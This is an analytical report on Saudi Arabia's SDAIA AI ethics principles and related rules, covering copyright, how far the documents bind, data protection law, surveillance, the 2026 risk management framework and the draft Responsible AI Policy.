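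Filtering is most practical for specialised models, whose developers know what is in their datasets. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says only that leaving out virus and toxin data "might prevent" dangerous designs. Filtering is much harder for a general chatbot, because the same chemistry may appear in a safety manual, a textbook and a recipe for poison, and a strict filter would also remove material that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

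Verifying users is technically easy if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. NTI proposes a managed platform that gives legitimate users computing resources and help with collaboration in exchange for oversight. That would make the checks more attractive to researchers, who otherwise have good reasons to prefer open release, which lets other laboratories test the model and small ones afford to use it. But many protein models are already free to download, and nobody can recall the copies. As with the risk tiers, the scientists who want to publish a model would also judge how risky it is.

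### Licences for training material

SDAIA's copyright rules would probably disrupt the industry most. Developers must have a licence for any intellectual property in their training data, which rules out indiscriminate copying from the web. Creators must also give permission before a system generates content based on their work, and the service should pay creators whose work was used in training.

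An image library can do this because it already has contracts with its photographers. A developer that trains a language model on billions of web pages cannot identify all the authors, let alone reach an agreement with each of them. It could train only on licensed and out-of-copyright material, but it would have less text, and the shortage might be worst for Arabic, which is already scarce online.

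SDAIA praises the image company Shutterstock for letting contributors opt out of AI training and for setting up a fund to pay them. This example does not meet SDAIA's own standard, which requires permission before use, because an opt-out lets the company use a picture until the photographer objects.

Customers also have a duty to check, before using a model, whether its developer trained it on protected content. A small company cannot do this if the developer keeps its training data secret. It could ask the seller for a written assurance or a promise to cover any copyright claim, but it still would not know what is in the data.

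## From the 2024 summit to 2026: how the documents were presented and whether they bind

The third Global AI Summit, in September 2024, was the first at which SDAIA could present finished ethics documents. More than 30,000 people attended over three days, and SDAIA counted over 25 launches and over 80 agreements in its closing press release, *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action* (PR Newswire, 2024). Several of the launches dealt with ethics, but none changed the AI Ethics Principles.

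### What SDAIA launched

Before the summit, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told reporters that the N in GAIN stood for "next, now and never". "Never" referred to ethics, "where AI has to stop", as Alhamawi reported in *Ethics first, then AI* (2024). This was a change of emphasis from two years earlier, when he had presented the draft principles mainly as a way to help innovation. He also said that SDAIA had modelled its framework on UNESCO's "7 principles", although UNESCO has ten principles and it is SDAIA's framework that has seven.

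Two of the launches were new texts. SDAIA and ICESCO, the Islamic world's organisation for education, science and culture, unveiled the Riyadh Charter for Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, which ties AI development to Islamic values. SDAIA also launched guidelines on deepfakes, but as in 2022, the document was a draft. SDAIA opened it for public consultation in the same announcement, according to PR Newswire's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity* (2024). The deepfake guidelines go further than the public guidelines by setting out what people who make deepfakes should do, for instance about consent. CMS now counts them among SDAIA's non-binding documents.

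The work with UNESCO was mostly about institutions. SDAIA signed an agreement to open the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh as a "Category 2" centre, meaning it works under UNESCO's auspices but is not part of it. A separate joint initiative was meant to provide a way to assess how ethically mature an AI system is. Its most concrete parts were a session for ministers and a first look at UNESCO's readiness assessment of Saudi Arabia, according to PR Newswire's *SDAIA Launches Initiative to Advance Ethical AI Research and Applications* (2024).

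SDAIA's AI Adoption Framework, from around the same time, adds little to the principles. It is a guide for organisations that want to start using AI, and it covers responsible use alongside strategy, staffing and technology.

Companies played a large part in the ethics programme. A Microsoft lawyer gave the opening speech on AI governance, and a panel on "stakeholder representation" featured executives from IBM and Huawei. All three companies signed agreements with SDAIA at the summit. They know the technology well, but stricter rules would also affect them.

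### A study of the documents as a bid for legitimacy

Saud al-Huwairini, a media scholar at King Saud University, has studied SDAIA's documents as public communication. His paper *الجهود الاتصالية للهيئة السعودية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) is based on the theory that organisations need people to see their actions as proper, and that official texts help persuade people that they are.

He found twelve AI documents on SDAIA's website and chose five: the public guidelines, a guide to AI ethics, a guide to bias, the May 2025 edition of the government guidelines, and a 2025 version of the AI Ethics Principles. He then sorted their passages under three kinds of legitimacy:

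- cognitive, which makes AI seem familiar, for example through definitions and references to international standards
- moral, which appeals to values such as fairness and privacy
- regulatory, which relies on laws, assigned roles and checks

He concludes that the 2024 documents mainly explain AI and raise awareness, while the 2025 documents assign responsibilities. In his view, SDAIA went from guide to regulator over that period.

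The choice of documents could explain much of this change. The government guidelines of January 2024, which are not in Al-Huwairini's sample, already covered roles and had a checklist. The 2023 text of the principles already named responsible officers and cited SDAIA's mandate. The apparent change over time may therefore be a difference between texts for the public and texts for organisations. Al-Huwairini also picked documents partly because they contained the kind of language he was looking for, and he gives no count of passages, so readers cannot check how large the shift was.

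He acknowledges that he did not measure the effect on the public or on organisations. His account of the 2025 version of the principles does not point to new powers either. He mentions its links to international standards and to SDAIA's organisational arrangements, but both were already in the 2023 preamble.

### Duties without penalties

Much of the 2023 text reads like law. In *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* SDAIA defines an "applying entity" as any body or individual that is *required* to comply. It uses "must" for many of the duties, and it does not permit systems in the unacceptable tier. It also tells each organisation to give people four roles:

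- The head of the organisation or its chief data officer approves the ethics plan and the annual ethics report, and takes unresolved problems to SDAIA.
- The compliance officer draws up the strategy and makes sure that outside suppliers follow data protection principles.
- The AI officer runs the ethics work from day to day and trains staff.
- The AI system assessor audits how the organisation develops and buys AI.

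The retailer with the hiring model would need to fill all four roles. SDAIA does not say the assessor must be independent of the team that built the model, and the listed duties do not include publishing the annual report.

The one-page chapter on compliance covers only voluntary registration and incentive badges. SDAIA measures a registered organisation by its progress through the checklist, the results of internal or external assessments, its own targets, and its level of compliance, including any badges it already holds. The last measure is partly circular, since the badges are supposed to reflect compliance. In 2023 SDAIA had not yet written the guide to the types of badge and how to earn them.

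A badge could help a buyer choose between two suppliers. But an organisation that expects a poor result can stay out of the scheme, so high scores among registered companies would be little evidence about the rest. The chapter sets no penalties, such as fines or orders to withdraw a system, so the retailer would lose only the chance of a badge under the principles if it appointed nobody and never registered.

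SDAIA may work with other government bodies to put the principles into effect in the sectors those bodies supervise, which could give the principles more force. The central bank, for example, could write a fairness test into its rules for lenders. A bank that failed the test would then be breaking the central bank's rules, whether or not SDAIA's document is itself binding.

### How lawyers read the documents

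Law firms mostly agree that the principles are not law, though they describe SDAIA's role differently. In an analysis on JD Supra, White & Case says that compliance is not mandatory. The firm treats the 2023 text as a draft, but its conclusion also holds for the final text, which has no penalties. CMS says that SDAIA's documents are non-binding unless linked to an enforceable law.

LegalcommunityMENA's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Ethics Principles 2.0* finds the principles obligatory in some places and optional in others, which is a fair description of the wording, and calls for clarity. Morrison Foerster makes the strongest claim, describing SDAIA as a "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority" under the principles, but the Arabic list of SDAIA's tasks does not include imposing penalties.

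The generative AI guidelines are clearer about whether they bind. According to JD Supra, both January 2024 documents state that they are for guidance and not obligatory. Al-Huwairini describes the language of the May 2025 government edition as mandatory, but that wording does not create a penalty, which would have to come from the data rules behind the guidelines.

### The laws that do bind

The most important binding law for AI in Saudi Arabia is the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL). It covers personal data whether an organisation uses it to train a model or enters it into a finished one. A committee formed by SDAIA's head can impose fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), and can double them for a repeat offence. Someone who discloses sensitive data to harm a person can go to prison for up to two years. People can also sue for compensation.

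SDAIA also enforces this law, and CMS says that most of SDAIA's enforcement work falls under it. SDAIA can therefore fine a company for misusing an applicant's health record, but it can only encourage the company to test its hiring model for bias.

The PDPL would not fill that gap by itself. A retailer could collect applications lawfully, store them securely and still use a model that ranks women lower. The Labour Law forbids discrimination by sex in hiring, so a rejected applicant might have a case, but she would first have to find out that a model had ranked her and that it treated women worse. The transparency principle would help her most, but it is not enforceable.

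Public bodies must also follow the National Data Management Office's rules on classifying and sharing data. The National Cybersecurity Authority enforces security controls, and finance, healthcare and aviation regulators apply their own rules to AI in their sectors. These laws and rules cover many of the same risks as the principles but leave out most of the AI-specific duties, such as setting a limit for unfairness or explaining a result.

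### Surveillance and social scoring

The state's own use of AI is the hardest case for a voluntary code. SDAIA rejects social scoring outright and says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, but it defines neither term. It also builds systems that come close to mass surveillance, such as its Baseer platform, which analyses camera footage of the crowds at the pilgrimage in Mecca.

Counting people to prevent a crush is a good use of cameras, and deadly crushes have happened there. Searching the same footage for one person's face could help find a lost child or track a government critic. SDAIA's clause does not specify which of these uses counts as mass surveillance, or whether that depends on the software, the number of people filmed or the purpose.

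The clause also does not cover some of the best-documented abuses, because hacking one person's phone is not mass surveillance and need not involve AI. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, and linked the operator to the Saudi government.

If a security agency did violate the principles, SDAIA, which answers to the Prime Minister, would have to object to a powerful part of the state. The PDPL offers limited help, since it lets public bodies process personal data without consent for security purposes. SDAIA could more realistically act against a company that scores its customers, but the principles give SDAIA no penalty to impose in either case.

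### The risk management framework of 2026

SDAIA published the National AI Risk Management Framework in April 2026, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an undated notice from the US International Trade Administration, calls the framework a draft open for consultation, and probably describes an earlier stage.

SDAIA restates the seven principles in the framework and grounds them in Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm, which are more specific than the undefined "cultural values" of the 2023 text. The main addition is a method for managing risk, in which an organisation describes its system, lists and scores the risks, decides what to do about each, and monitors the system after launch.

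The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, each rated from 1 to 4. Likelihood ranges from rare (under 1% a year) to near-certain (50% or more), and impact ranges from low to catastrophic. A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic.

Suppose the retailer thinks its hiring model is likely (3) to treat women unfairly and rates the impact as high (3). The score is 9, which is high. If better testing makes the harm unlikely (2), the score falls to 6, which is medium. The retailer can then launch the model, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.

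Multiplying likelihood by impact is quick but crude. A rare leak of a whole country's health records scores 4 (1 × 4), the same as clumsy wording that is near-certain to appear in office memos (4 × 1). A catastrophic harm with a 40% chance each year scores 12, which is only "high". A sensible organisation would review any risk with a catastrophic impact separately, whatever its score.

SDAIA's worked example is a government agency that uses a language model to draft reports. Staff review all the output and may enter only non-sensitive information, which would exclude the health office's letter about a patient. The example still lists eight risks, all rated medium. Gowling WLG calls the framework a flexible guide but expects it to influence later decisions on enforcement and liability. A court might one day ask why a company ignored a method the state recommended.

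Other Saudi bodies have mostly taken the same soft approach. The telecoms regulator calls its July 2026 guide to AI adoption for technology companies advisory and non-binding. The National Cybersecurity Authority took comments on its draft *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* until August.

### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA proposed a much bigger change on 3 April 2026, when it opened a month-long consultation on a Responsible AI Policy. The draft would apply to government, companies, non-profits and individuals, and would make SDAIA the supervisor of AI systems in the Kingdom, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). It would also introduce registration for certain applications, ethics labels and audits of high-risk systems, as the consultancy Access Partnership notes.

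| Subject | 2023 text | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting systems by risk | No one has the job | SDAIA publishes a register of systems by risk level |
| High-risk systems | Conformity assessments by an unnamed assessor | No release until SDAIA has accredited safety reports and test results |
| Worst tier | Not permitted, but no means of enforcement | Release prohibited; SDAIA can order suspension |
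| Registration | Voluntary | Required for certain applications |
| Breaches | No penalty | Suspension orders for critical or high-risk systems; "deterrent measures" against providers |

The draft would fill most of the gaps in the 2023 text. If SDAIA classed the hiring model as high-risk, its developer would need approval before releasing it. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors, so a small retailer would probably have more time.

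Some problems would remain. SDAIA would have to accredit its own high-risk systems unless it brought in someone else, and it would need enough specialists to review tests without long delays. According to Digital Policy Alert, developers would also have to put tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI output. That would make one of the least workable recommendations in the public guidelines mandatory.

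SDAIA's existing mandate lets it set standards and monitor compliance, but shutting down a company's system is a much stronger power. A cabinet decision or a law would give that power a firmer legal basis.

According to CMS, no such law is on the way. The only recent bill with AI in its title, the Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, would let foreign organisations keep data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws, in "data embassies". It does not regulate AI systems, and the government has not enacted it.

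UNESCO's ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026 brought more attention to the subject, but it had no power to make Saudi rules. On 8 September, a week before the forum opened, the OECD's policy database entry *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) marked the policy as binding but also as "proposed or under development". The entry lists early results such as greater awareness, even though SDAIA has yet to adopt the policy. According to the entry, further regulations and compliance mechanisms are expected before the policy becomes fully enforceable. The AI Ethics Principles therefore have the same legal force as in 2023, and organisations can still ignore them without penalty unless another law applies.
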